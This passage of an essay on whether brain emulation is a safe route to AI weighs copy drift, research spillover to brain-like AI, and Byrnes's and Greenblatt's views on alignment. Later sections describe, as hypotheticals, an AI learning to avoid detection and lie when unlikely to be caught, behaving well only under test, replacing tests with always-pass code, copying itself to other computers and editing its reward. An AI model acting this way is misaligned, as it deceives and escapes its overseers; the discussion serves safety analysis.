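The dip depends heavily on $n$. If $n$ is 2, so that decency builds up gradually as copies improve, safety never falls below 0.36. If $n$ is 1, there is no dip, and every step towards the brain improves safety. The safety of an exact copy, at the right-hand end of the curve, depends on $c$. Somebody who thinks power corrupts most people might halve $c$ to 0.3, which would make an exact copy no safer than AI built from the ground up.

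The left-hand end has changed most since 2017. Eth assumed that programmers would devise the algorithms, which would make the resulting AI tidier than a brain. Scaled learning instead produces systems with billions of weights that nobody designed. If these systems are about as messy as a brain, $b$ is close to zero and most of the fall disappears. Language models also learn a lot about human values from text, so likeness to the brain is no longer the only source of such values.

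A single axis also doesn't show which parts of the brain a copy gets right. In Byrnes's model, the instincts behind sympathy come from the Steering Subsystem, which is less than a tenth of the brain by volume. A project could copy more than 90 percent of a brain perfectly and still leave those instincts out, or it could get them right early by starting with the hypothalamus and brainstem. The sharp rise at the end of Eth's curve is therefore much less certain than the general warning that a nearly complete copy of a good person might not be good.

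### A thousand copies for ten years

Suppose a trusted safety researcher agrees to be scanned, and a project runs a thousand copies of her until each has lived another ten years, producing 10,000 years of research in total. At five times human speed, this would take two years and use about a fifth of the AI chips the 2026 memo expects the world to have at the end of 2027. At Hanson's thousandfold speed, it would take less than four days, and each copy might live through about eleven months while its human supervisors slept for one night.

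Some of the changes would affect every copy. If the model's learning rules were slightly wrong, all thousand would drift in the same direction, perhaps becoming a little less anxious or a little less kind each year. Other changes would differ from copy to copy, since anyone changes over ten years, and how they change may depend on their circumstances. One writer in the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* doubts that even a single person's values always settle into one equilibrium, and guesses that the result depends on the environment. A copy that spent the decade managing 200 others might end up with different values from one that spent it proving theorems. Age itself should matter less, since Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible to compete only after a few subjective centuries.

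The project could also cause drift by rewarding results. Suppose ten of the thousand copies become slightly careless about safety checks and therefore finish 10 percent more work. Each month, the project divides its computing power in proportion to output, making more copies of the productive researchers and stopping some of the others. Even if no copy changes its mind after the first month and managers only fund what works, the ratio of careless to careful copies grows by 10 percent a month. It starts at 10 to 990 and passes one to one after a little over four years. After ten years, 99.9 percent of the copies are careless.

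Testing would catch some copies of an emulated person that become dangerous. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1 percent chance per year of becoming dangerous, and a test catches 99 percent of dangerous copies but wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones. After ten years, about ten copies would be dangerous. The test would flag about 20 copies, half of them wrongly, and there would be about a 10 percent chance that it missed at least one dangerous copy. Comparing the copies with each other would help find outliers, but it would not reveal a drift they all shared.

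To check whether the copies had all drifted in the same way, the project could restart the researcher as she was on the day of the scan and ask her to question the older copies. No human institution has been able to do this, and the ability is probably the best argument for trusting emulations. But she would be ten years behind on the research. She might not be able to tell whether an older copy had dropped a principle for good reasons or bad ones, and the older copy would know which arguments she found persuasive.

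Shulman proposes to limit drift by deleting each copy after a set time and starting again from the saved state. If the project did this every month, no copy would have more than a month to drift, but each would remember at most a month of research and have to rely on notes from its predecessors, who might have drifted themselves. The project could instead let one copy keep learning, test her thoroughly, and use her as the new starting point. It would then have to monitor only one copy over a long period, but any fault it missed would spread to all thousand copies.

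The project could also test emulations in staged situations. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they cannot tell from reality, and to be especially loyal whenever something unusual happens, in case it is a test. This could keep them honest for as long as they believed somebody might be testing them, but it would give the project little evidence about what they would do after they had taken control of the tests.

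The 2026 memo expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI system. Researchers can see much more of what happens inside language models, and by the time an emulation existed, they would have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI. The memo also questions how trustworthy people are, especially in circumstances as strange as an emulation's. Making an emulation much smarter would be even harder to check, because its operators would not have chosen its architecture.

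The point about testing is persuasive for the first emulations. At the memo's prices, 10,000 one-hour tests of an emulated person would cost between $80 million and $400 million, while developers can test a language model millions of times for much less. The point about inspection is less clear, because an emulation's operators could also read every value in the program and replay any thought, as Shulman suggests, though they would have to develop methods for interpreting what they saw.

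The researcher has one advantage over any new AI system, because she has lived an ordinary life for several decades among people who knew her. That record is good evidence of how an unmodified copy would behave over an afternoon, but much weaker evidence of how a copy would behave after ten years among copies of itself. For long projects, there seems to be little reason to trust the copy more than a well-tested AI system.

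## What brain research gives to AI on the way to emulation

Even if brain emulations turned out to be safe, the research needed to create them could do harm before the first one existed. Emulating a brain requires finding out how neurons behave and learn, and a company building brain-like AI could use the same knowledge. Emulation researchers could do most of the work, only for someone else to build brain-like AI first. Even a small spillover could matter. On one set of invented numbers, doubling the pace of emulation does no good if it also speeds up brain-like AI by 7 percent.

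### The objection from 2011 to 2026

The worry goes back at least to 2011, when a group met for two days after the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The group had some reason to favour emulation, since its members put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14 percent if AI built from the ground up came first. But they expected brain-like AI to arrive before emulation, and they thought that pushing emulation technology would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. They tentatively advised against speeding up emulation. This need not conflict with the more favourable 2009 poll that Salamon reports, because emulation might be the safest technology to have even if rushing to develop it is a bad idea.

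In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom, too, expected emulation research to help brain-like AI first, the route he ranked as the least safe.

The 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a true copy of a person would be more or less an aligned general intelligence, but that research towards one brings dangerous AI closer until it completely succeeds. Researchers will learn to emulate the brain a piece at a time, and some of the pieces will be useful to AI developers, who are better than neuroscientists at applying ideas about intelligence. Those pieces will reach the developers because results, tools and staff all move between laboratories. According to the essay, most programmes will stall before they completely succeed, and the research is harmful when anywhere between 5 and 95 percent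 of the problems have been solved.

The author sees a precedent in the history of AI safety research. In the author's view, researchers who worked closely with real AI methods made AI more capable but did not learn how to align it, and neither did those who kept their distance.

### Whether progress has to come in pieces

Emulation will almost certainly come in pieces. For it to come all at once, a project would have to spend 95 percent of its time building a scanner, learn nothing about brains along the way, and then get all the data together. Real progress has been uneven, with maps of fly brains well ahead of maps of mouse brains, and models of signalling well ahead of models of learning. The essay also uses "partial emulation" very broadly, to include a model of one neuron that stays accurate over a long period and the tools for making such a model.

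A single project could in theory do all the work itself and publish nothing until it had emulated a person, but the author doubts that anyone could keep such a large project secret for so long. Another idea is to scan a brain in such detail that nobody needs to understand how it works to copy it. This is coherent, but a team that never built a small model couldn't find out whether its method worked before using up a human brain.

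### Which pieces would help AI developers

The next step is more doubtful, because many partial emulations would be nearly worthless to a company that already has good language models. The essay accepts that a copy with fixed connections, accurate for a minute or so, would be about as useful as a current language model.

The dangerous piece is the method by which the cortex learns, which AI developers could use without the rest of what emulation requires. Copying a person takes both that person's wiring and the rules by which neurons change. Most differences between people are in the wiring, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, so the field would need to work out the rules roughly once and could then reuse them for everyone. A developer of brain-like AI needs only the rules, and can let the system form its own connections through training. The rules need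 not even be quite right, since a small error that would leave a copied person confused or cold might make no difference to a product.

The order of discoveries within emulation research matters. If researchers find the brain's rules first, work on brain-like AI can go ahead while emulation researchers are still acquiring the equipment to scan a brain. Emulation has a chance of keeping up if a complete human wiring map already exists when someone finds the rules. Byrnes thinks that even then the two would arrive at about the same time at best, and that emulation would need a lot of secrecy and luck to get a lead of a few years.

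One participant in the essay's discussion replies that an emulated mouse would never turn into a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran. The essay's author is more worried about what somebody else might do with the mouse, such as making many copies of its cortex, joining them together and training the result. If a simplified mouse brain needs four to seven high-end chips, a version a hundred times larger would need 400 to 700, far fewer than large AI companies have. But that estimate is for a simplified model that might not learn at all, and nobody knows whether joining a hundred mouse cortices would produce anything clever.

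The same participant points out that developers can already read every number inside a language model and still have no good theory of how it thinks, so they might learn just as little from a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain. That seems right, but it is less reassuring about whether they could improve the copy by enlarging and training it, since they improved language models that way without a good theory.

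AI companies are making rapid progress without any help from brain research, which might make the question moot. One answer is that an emulation is worth having only if it can do something that the AI of the time cannot, and that ability would exist in a computer before the whole person did. This argument works against people who want emulations for their brilliance, but less well against those who want them for their trustworthiness. A copied researcher no cleverer than existing AI might still be worth having if people had better reason to believe her, and her honesty would be of little use to a rival company.

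### Whether the pieces leak

Neuroscientists mostly publish their results, so anyone can get them. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that after researchers openly released the wiring of a male fruit fly's nervous system, developers quickly had simulations of it playing the video game Doom, parking cars and trading Bitcoin. This is good evidence that brain data spreads fast, but it does little to show that the data makes AI more capable, because a programmer can connect the output of a simulated neuron to almost anything.

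AI companies would welcome more useful results from brain research. A neuroscientist at Flourish, the brain-like AI company, wants to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm". Flourish has a commercial reason to look for it, because by the company's own figures, which Deutscher reports, a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information.

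The author also bases one of the few exceptions to the argument on Flourish. If it or another group has already worked out the brain's learning method but has not yet used it to build a powerful AI, an emulation project has little left to reveal. It might then be worth racing to finish the human emulation.

### Whether the work does harm until it succeeds

Whether an emulation programme lowers risk on average depends on how much its partial results advance AI and on its chance of finishing before general AI arrives by another route. Suppose an emulation completed in time would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and the partial results would raise it by 1 point whether or not anyone finished. The programme then lowers risk on average if its chance of finishing in time is above 10 percent. If the partial results add 5 points, the chance has to be above 50 percent. These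 numbers are invented, but probably no emulation programme today has even a 10 percent chance of finishing in time.

However, the slow pace of the work also limits the harm. If scaled learning produces general AI in the early 2030s, a partial emulation that would have helped AI developers in 2045 will come too late to do harm. The argument is strongest if scaled learning stalls or governments halt it, because a missing idea from the brain could then restart progress in AI.

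The author objects only to programmes that set out to reproduce human intelligence, a narrower claim than the title suggests, and thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon. The author claims no expertise in neuroscience and describes these opinions as mostly recent.

### What has crossed from neuroscience to AI so far

The author's impression is that AI has taken few ideas from brain research so far, which suggests that brain research is not a rich source of them. The latest evidence is roughly consistent with this impression. Renato Duarte, a computational neuroscientist, analysed citations between the two fields for The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He writes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in their actual machinery. Much of what AI does take from neuroscience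 is classical concepts, while neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI. He also finds that the connection is real and growing stronger.

Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, calling neuroscience a long-standing and important driver of progress in AI. They were asking for more investment in research that joins the two fields, and many of them work in it. The disagreement is partly about when neuroscience contributed. The artificial neural network began as a rough sketch of a brain, and early image-recognition networks borrowed their layout from studies of the visual cortex. It is much harder to name a feature of today's language models that came from a neuroscience result of the past ten years.

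The essay attributes the thin record to neuroscience not having got very far, which left little to take. This may well be true, but it also means that the record could never count against the argument. A better test is what AI developers have done with good brain data. Neuroscientists have published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 500 million synapses and recordings from over 70,000 neurons. It has not led to any obvious improvement in AI. The essay accepts that this is some argument for wiring maps being safe, though human cortex might yield ideas that mouse cortex does not.

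### Byrnes's case for wiring maps

Byrnes partly agrees with the essay. In the discussion below it, he guesses that someone who announces plans for emulation research without giving details will probably do net harm. But he has argued since 2023 that connectomes are an exception, and he says certain connectome projects are among the things he is most enthusiastic about.

Byrnes's reasons come from his distinction between the brain's learning part, chiefly the cortex, and the steering part that supplies its drives. A connectome shows the cortex at one moment, after learning has shaped it, so using it to work out how the cortex learns is a bit like trying to work out gradient descent from a language model's finished weights. Byrnes also thinks the cortex uses much the same circuit all over, so a small laboratory can learn most of what there is to know from a small piece. He says "that horse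 has left the barn long ago" about cortex research, which already includes tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex.

Byrnes describes the steering part, by contrast, as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers carefully work out about ten of these groups a year, so if there are 3,000, finishing will take 300 years at that rate. A wiring map would show which groups connect to which, and so which ones to study first, though it would not explain any of them by itself.

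Byrnes wants to understand how human kindness works before anyone can build a brain-like AI, and he does not expect commercial pressure to produce that understanding. A company can build a capable AI without understanding compassion, so that research will happen only with separate funding. Companies will look for the brain's learning method anyway, because nobody can build brain-like AI without it. This difference makes research on kindness one of the clearest cases for differential technological development in brain research.

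He is not worried about copying without understanding, because he thinks it is impractical. He says that even the fastest modern computer cannot simulate the individual transistors of Pong, a 1972 video game, at full speed, but a programmer who understands the game can write a version that runs on almost anything.

The essay replies that a project to emulate a whole person has to map the cortex as well, so the benefit from the steering part does not excuse it. It also objects to the form of the argument, because many people have proposed work that would advance AI a little and safety a lot, and the results have been bad. Funders could not tell the good proposals from the bad ones, so the essay concludes that they should look elsewhere, even though some may be good. Byrnes answers that people still have to judge each argument on its merits, or they will make the same mistake as those who ignore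 every warning of disaster because earlier ones were false.

Much of the disagreement between the author and Byrnes is about timing. The author believes general AI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, admits that hardly anyone agrees, and does not want to shorten that time. Byrnes expects it sooner, but he also thinks that nobody can delay it forever and that alignment research takes decades.

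Byrnes hopes for a bare-bones human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 if money is short, and researchers would then need years to make sense of it. That is too late if scaled learning reaches general AI in the next ten years, but it would still be useful if AI stalls or governments slow it down. An early map of only the steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, would avoid most of the spillover and should arrive sooner. But these structures lie deep in the brain, where living tissue is hardest to record from.

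### Five brains for $150 million

Marblestone and Payne propose a budget for a similar idea in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They ask the United States Congress for $30 million a year for five years to map five mammal brains and publish the results. Two would come from laboratory mice, one male and one female. The other three would be from a prairie vole, which bonds with a single partner; a tree shrew, which is fiercely territorial; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies. By comparing the brains, researchers could see which parts of the reward circuits vary with an animal's social life.

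Marblestone and Payne argue that when companies reward a language model for answers people like, this changes its outward behaviour but seems to leave any hidden goals unchanged, much as a sociopath can learn to act caring. Mammals have several layers of circuits deep in the brain that issue competing rewards and keep one another in check. Under the proposal, a diagram of those circuits might serve as a reference design for AI.

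The budget looks optimistic. It depends on mapping a mouse brain for about $30 million in the near future, whereas a 2023 estimate for doing this with electron microscopes, adjusted for cheaper proofreading, is roughly $290–560 million. Marblestone and Payne plan to use expansion microscopy, which should be cheaper, and to spread the cost of the equipment over five brains. They know the methods well, but they also have an interest in seeing them funded, because Payne runs E11 Bio, which is developing the technology, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that set up E11 Bio.

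Researchers with a wiring diagram would also still be far from a well-behaved AI. Naked mole-rats cooperate closely within their own colony but can be vicious to outsiders. If engineers faithfully copied the circuit behind this behavior, they would get an AI that was loyal to whoever it took for its colony. Researchers would have to work out without the diagram's help which features of animal sociability are worth having.

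The proposal lists benefits for AI, including a wiring template for energy-efficient brain-inspired chips and training for students in brain-inspired AI engineering. The order of work is also awkward, since the team would finish mapping the whole male mouse in the second year and concentrate on labelling reward circuits in the third. Anyone who shares Byrnes's reasons for wanting the map should ask for the hypothalamus and brainstem first.

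### Filling gaps in an emulation with machine learning

People building brain emulations will be short of data for a long time, so they will be tempted to use machine learning to fill in what they could not measure. The more cautious way is to learn how a visible feature of a neuron predicts what it does, then apply that relationship elsewhere. For example, researchers showed in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. The bolder way is to adjust the unknown values until the whole model performs well. Two fruit-fly models from 2024 were built this way, one trained on a task and the other on overall behaviour.

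A brain model can match every recording and still have the wrong internal parameters, which can make it respond differently from the brain after learning. Suppose a neuron's response is its input multiplied by the strength of a synapse, $w$, and by the neuron's own sensitivity, $g$. In the real brain, $w = 2$ and $g = 3$. The model is trained only on the response and settles on $w = 3$ and $g = 2$, which also gives six times the input. If learning then strengthens the synapse by 1 in both, the real neuron responds with $3 \times 3 = 9$ times the input and the copy with $4 \times 2 = 8$. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, so many errors of this kind are possible.

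Using training to fill gaps in a brain emulation is a problem for the safety argument, which holds that a copy will want what the original wanted because the same causes are at work inside it. Each time, training replaces one of those causes with whatever worked in training. Finding something that works is usually easier than finding what the person's own brain does, and usefulness is easier to measure than likeness to a human. The more gaps a project fills this way, the more its product resembles an ordinary AI with some human parts.

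Which parts of the brain training fills in probably matters more than how many. Filling in the part of a copied researcher's brain that steadies her eyes would matter little, but filling in her reaction to another person's distress would replace what the project was trying to preserve. Tests would not easily reveal this, because her trainers would have adjusted the model until it behaved like her on their recordings. They would learn very little from seeing it match those recordings.

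A participant in the discussion of the essay expects the first results to be snapshots that behave like a given person for a limited time. One copy could split a problem into parts and hand them to other copies, which might split them further. The appeal is that one person can check another's work more confidently than she can trust an unfamiliar AI. The essay's author thinks copies that last 30 seconds would be hopeless at this, because they could not tell good work from bad, and is quite sceptical even of copies that last 30 minutes. The author starts to find the idea plausible at five or ten hours and thinks a month is probably enough. But a copy that stays accurate for many months must learn as a person does, which may be nearly as hard to achieve as a copy that lasts indefinitely.

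The kind of error also matters. If each neuron is slightly noisy, the mistakes might cancel out. The author expects a worse kind of error, in which whole processes are missing, so that a copy fails to form new concepts or feels no dread about things that should frighten it.

### Models trained on human choices and brain recordings

Some researchers train a network to predict what people do without modelling the brain's biology. Centaur, which a team of cognitive scientists released in 2025, is a version of Meta's language model Llama further trained on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. For people who were not in its training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had written for particular experiments. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability a model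 gave to the choice the person made, so Centaur typically gave that choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the specialised models.

That is impressive for one model across so many tasks, but it is not evidence that Centaur has human motives. Centaur predicts selfish choices as readily as generous ones because it has learned what people do and has nothing to gain or lose from their choices. Most of its data also comes from situations where little was at risk, whereas the safety question is how a mind would behave with a great deal of power.

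Other teams train AI models on brain data. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others have released or begun building large models of human or mouse brains this year. They are betting tens of millions of dollars that these models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. In November, the researchers Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

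Stanford's project aims to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is around 140 hours each, far more than most volunteers spend in a scanner. The project uses functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen and flow as a sign of brain activity, and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. It has no results yet.

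Neither method can measure single neurons. The 2026 memo calls it very doubtful that anyone could work out the rules of learning from such coarse measurements, because each one averages over thousands or millions of cells and many different rules would give the same reading. A "digital twin" trained on them would therefore be a simulation, and could not support the claim that it inherits anybody's motives. The coarseness also has an advantage, because AI companies could not work out the brain's learning rules from this data either. If Stanford's model predicts brain activity without explaining it, it will probably be fairly harmless and not much use for alignment.

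### Links between brains and computers

Another kind of hybrid connects a living person's brain to a machine. Some people hope such links would keep humans in charge of AI by letting them follow and direct it more closely than they can with a keyboard. These links could also arrive long before emulation, because they need to read only a small part of the brain.

A 2025 experiment at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes that surgeons had placed in the speech area of a man's brain. Motor neurone disease had left him almost unable to speak clearly. A trained network turned the signals into a synthetic voice almost instantly. Listeners understood more than half of his words through the device and about 4 percent without it. The device is valuable to him, but it restores an ability that most people already have. A link that worked this well would give someone who can talk normally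 no extra control over an AI.

A brain-computer link would be useful for safety only if it helped people make decisions better or faster, and reading a brain more precisely does neither. If an AI makes a thousand decisions a second and its operator can consider one, the operator reviews 0.1 percent of them, however good the electrodes are. The essay treats some spillover from brain-reading technology as acceptable if the technology offered a good way to make people more intelligent, but finds no way it would.

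Links also have a version of the gap-filling problem. Devices that turn brain signals into text often use a language model to choose between words that the signals leave uncertain. The poorer the signal, the more the device relies on what people usually say, and the user may accept the result because it sounds about right. The same could happen with decisions. An AI that guessed what its operator wanted from a few noisy signals would seem to be under human control while making most of the choices itself.

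This work could help emulation considerably, because better links need better recordings from living brains, and emulation lacks those recordings most. In the discussion of the essay, one participant mentions Merge, a company that is developing ultrasound methods and may combine them with gene therapy to record single neurons throughout the brain. If that worked, researchers could record from the deep structures that Byrnes wants to understand. They could also watch the cortex learn, which is impossible with a map of dead tissue, so his argument that wiring maps are fairly safe would not apply to these recordings.

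## Whether language models are easier to align than brain-like AI

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be far harder to align than today's language models. If he is right, spillover from brain research is much more worrying than it would otherwise be. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence, meaning AI that can figure out almost anything much better and faster than people can. He thinks a different kind of AI will reach superintelligence instead, with very little warning.

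### The case for language models

A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote, so its behaviour starts out close to theirs. If it answers a frightened person gently, that is mostly because people often do. It also picks up common sense about what a request means. Somebody who asks for help making paper clips does not want a factory built over the whole town, and the model has been trained on enough text to respond accordingly.

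Byrnes agrees that imitation explains most of what language models can do. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he illustrates this with made-up numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights might write a correct proof with a probability of $10^{-50}$. After pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, the probability might be 0.1 percent. Training on human feedback might raise it to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks to 30 percent. One way to compare the stages is to count how many times each doubles the probability:

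$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.3}{10^{-3}} \approx 8$$

On these numbers, pretraining does about 95 percent of the work and all the later training does the rest.

Language models also do much of their harder thinking in words. A standard network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it solves a long problem by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. A person or another model can read this text, called the chain of thought, and look for plans to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls this monitoring a unique opportunity for safety but warns that it may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) finds that it works better than watching a model's actions alone, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

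The other advantage of language models is that training the most capable ones takes a lot of computation. Training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which only a few companies could afford at the time, in data centres that are hard to hide. Researchers also had years to find problems in weaker models that could not do much harm. These conditions give people more chances to notice a model's bad aims, though they do not make its aims any better.

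### The method Byrnes expects

Byrnes does not think language models will ever reach general intelligence, whatever extra training companies give them. One of his tests is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. People have done this, so some algorithm can do it. He thinks somebody will eventually find that algorithm, or one much like it, by working out how the brain learns.

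His main evidence is the cortex, which he regards as more or less a single learning algorithm, built from about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same brain design has produced farming, science and rockets. Someone trying out a new kind of remote-controlled flying robot gets much better within a few hours, without needing engineers to redesign their brain first.

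Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which language models lack and partly make up for with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. The brain proves that a physical system can learn this way, but it is much weaker evidence that the method is simple enough for a small group to discover.

He guesses that one consumer gaming card could train a human-level mind from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. Taking GPT-4 as the comparison, that would be $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about $10^{16}$ operations a second at best, so they would need

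$$\frac{2\times 10^{22}}{10^{16}} = 2\times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 23\ \text{days}$$

This is close to Byrnes's guess of a couple of weeks. He expects that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford to do it. The hardware overhang would be enormous, since the world already has millions of such chips.

He also expects superintelligence to come very soon after the new method first does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence. He thinks it might take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. His upper limit in calendar time is two years, in which a team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work. By contrast, he says that in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research.

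Imitation again explains the difference. A language model becomes useful early because it can copy what people already know, but it is less clear how it could get far beyond that. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from the beginning, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself, so it might look useless for years. But Byrnes thinks anything that could stop it from passing human level would also have stopped it from reaching human level, so a system that reached human level would keep improving. If its developers did get stuck, they could look for tricks in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have written about the details of the brain.

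This takeoff would not depend on AI improving its own design, although self-improvement could speed it up further. Byrnes thinks the developers might have a superintelligence before they finish testing the method and before anyone sells a product based on it. He puts its arrival at "probably 5 to 25 years" away but says nobody really knows.

### Aims from imitation and aims from reward

Byrnes illustrates the danger of brain-like AI with an example in which a man called Ahmed is queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds if people join it. The observer may join too if he likes ice cream, but seeing Ahmed there does not make him want to do what Ahmed does, or care whether Ahmed gets his ice cream. He could understand Ahmed's feelings perfectly well and still treat them only as facts to use, as a hunter treats the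 feelings of a deer.

Most people react differently because they have an innate wish to fit in and some innate concern for others. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to have neither unless its programmers write them into its reward function. In pretraining, by contrast, when the next word in a text is "sorry", the model becomes more likely to write "sorry" in that situation, whether or not anything rewards it for apologising. Human brains don't turn observations directly into actions in this way. People copy those they admire and often avoid copying those they despise.

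An obvious solution is to reward a brain-like system for behaving well. The difficulty is that a reward can depend only on what somebody, or some program, detects. Suppose a lie gains the system 1 unit of reward, a detected lie costs it 20, and the chance of detection is $d$. The expected reward for lying is

$$1 - 20d$$

so lying pays whenever the chance of detection is below 5 percent. Raising the penalty to 200 lowers the threshold to 0.5 percent, but it also gives the system more reason to find out who is watching. Byrnes argues that such a system would end up with the aim of not getting caught. It might then behave well in every test and turn on people once it could get away with it.

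Other failures can happen without any attempt to deceive. If a programmer rewards the system for code that passes its tests, the system might replace the tests with a line that always reports success. The system might also misjudge a plan it has never tried. A brain-like AI would choose plans using its own learned estimate of how rewarding they will be, and the real reward would correct that estimate only afterwards. This is soon enough for a new chess opening, but it would be too late if the AI had already copied itself to another company's computers or edited its own reward function.

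A brain-like AI would also keep learning while it worked, so a test would apply only to the system as it was when tested. Byrnes imagines one that has spent six months planning a new company. A weaker AI supervising it could not judge the plan by checking one decision in a thousand, because each decision would rest on six months of knowledge that the supervisor did not have.

He has some hope. He guesses that the part of the human reward function behind compassion and norm-following is equivalent to dozens or hundreds of lines of code, though nobody yet knows what those lines are.

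Byrnes's argument is quite convincing about a system that learns only from reward, but it is less certain that brain-like AI would be such a system. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replies in the discussion of the first essay that developers can mix imitation with reinforcement learning in almost any kind of AI. He thinks even human brains would probably perform better if somebody could modify them to also learn from a vast amount of imitation. Companies would have a commercial reason to try this with an early brain-like system, because imitation would make the system useful sooner.

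That would help with safety only if imitation shaped the system's goals. If a language model merely supplied information to a planner that pursued reward, the planner would have plenty of information about kindness, but its goal would still be reward. Much would depend on whether the language model or the planner chose the actions.

### Why nobody has found it yet

If a method as good as the one Byrnes describes existed, one might expect somebody to have found it already, because AI companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better methods and whoever found it would become extremely rich. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make so much money. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, which he says people could have invented many years earlier. He also mentions causation, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl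 and others gave it a simple mathematical framework.

His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859. It had long carried a million-dollar prize but was still unsolved in 2025, and he suggested that the proof might be elegant and still very hard to find. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the question. This supports part of his argument, since the long failure to solve the problem did not mean it had no solution. It also suggests that AI could help find the brain's learning method much sooner than human neuroscientists would.

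Byrnes disagrees with that last point because he expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines and programming software. That was easier to believe in 2025 than it is now. He adds that it would make little difference if he were wrong, because the new method would be just as dangerous whoever found it.

### Whether the takeoff would be sudden

Greenblatt does not think a simple core would lead to fast progress. He says a guide of about 30 pages could explain much of how modern language models work, but it took many years of research to get from the basic idea to today's models. He expects the same of a brain-like method. Its first versions would be inefficient, and developers would run them on large clusters of chips, probably in combination with language models. He expects that somebody will use a large cluster to train a system that can automate large parts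 of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

He also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. Programs took many years to get from the level of ordinary Go players to the level of the best, and some became quite strong by imitating people. From AlphaZero's results, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one took roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. He measures that gap as 5.5 standard deviations of human ability. For AI in general, he expects each tenfold increase in computation to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best humans. If that rate held for the whole gap, crossing it would take

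$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times as much computation.

Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that takes years to remove but still lets the method do impressive things in the meantime, and he cannot think of one. Greenblatt proposes efficiency as the bottleneck. He can imagine the first versions needing a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and he thinks closing that gap would take a while.

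These two positions are closer than they seem. If Byrnes is right that an efficient version needs $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a version a thousand times less efficient would need $2 \times 10^{25}$, about as many as GPT-4. Far more companies can afford that now than in 2022. So even on Greenblatt's account, the early versions might come from a fairly small company that nobody was watching closely, though the world would have more time to react than Byrnes expects.

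### Abilities once thought beyond language models

People have often been wrong about what language models cannot do. When Byrnes published his essays in 2025, a reader who works with mathematics replied that OpenAI's o3 model would give him a false proof more than 95 percent of the time if he asked it to prove anything difficult, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled less than a year and a half later.

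This is strong evidence against particular proposed limits, such as an inability to do original mathematics. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's main claim, because a computer can check a proof line by line and nobody can check a plan for a new company that way. A model that proves theorems could still be unable to run a business for five years. But every ability that language models gain makes it less likely that general intelligence requires another method, and Byrnes has not published a full argument for why they cannot reach it. He says that he could be wrong and that people should prepare for that.

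Byrnes would not find it very comforting even if language models reached general intelligence first. They might go on to invent brain-like AI, and he sees no particular reason to expect them to be wiser or better at cooperating than people. His most important objection is that they would probably reach general intelligence through much more reinforcement learning, which would weaken the imitation that made them fairly safe.

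### What reinforcement learning does to a model's aims

Byrnes divides a model's behaviour into three types: kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn ruthless given the chance, and everything else, such as rambling or rudeness. Pretraining produces far more of the first type than the second, because people who write kindly do not usually turn on their readers. Training on human feedback removes much of the rambling and rudeness, but it does not separate the two types of kindness, so their ratio stays about the same. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks then rewards any method that passes the check, and Byrnes expects this to favour ruthlessness.

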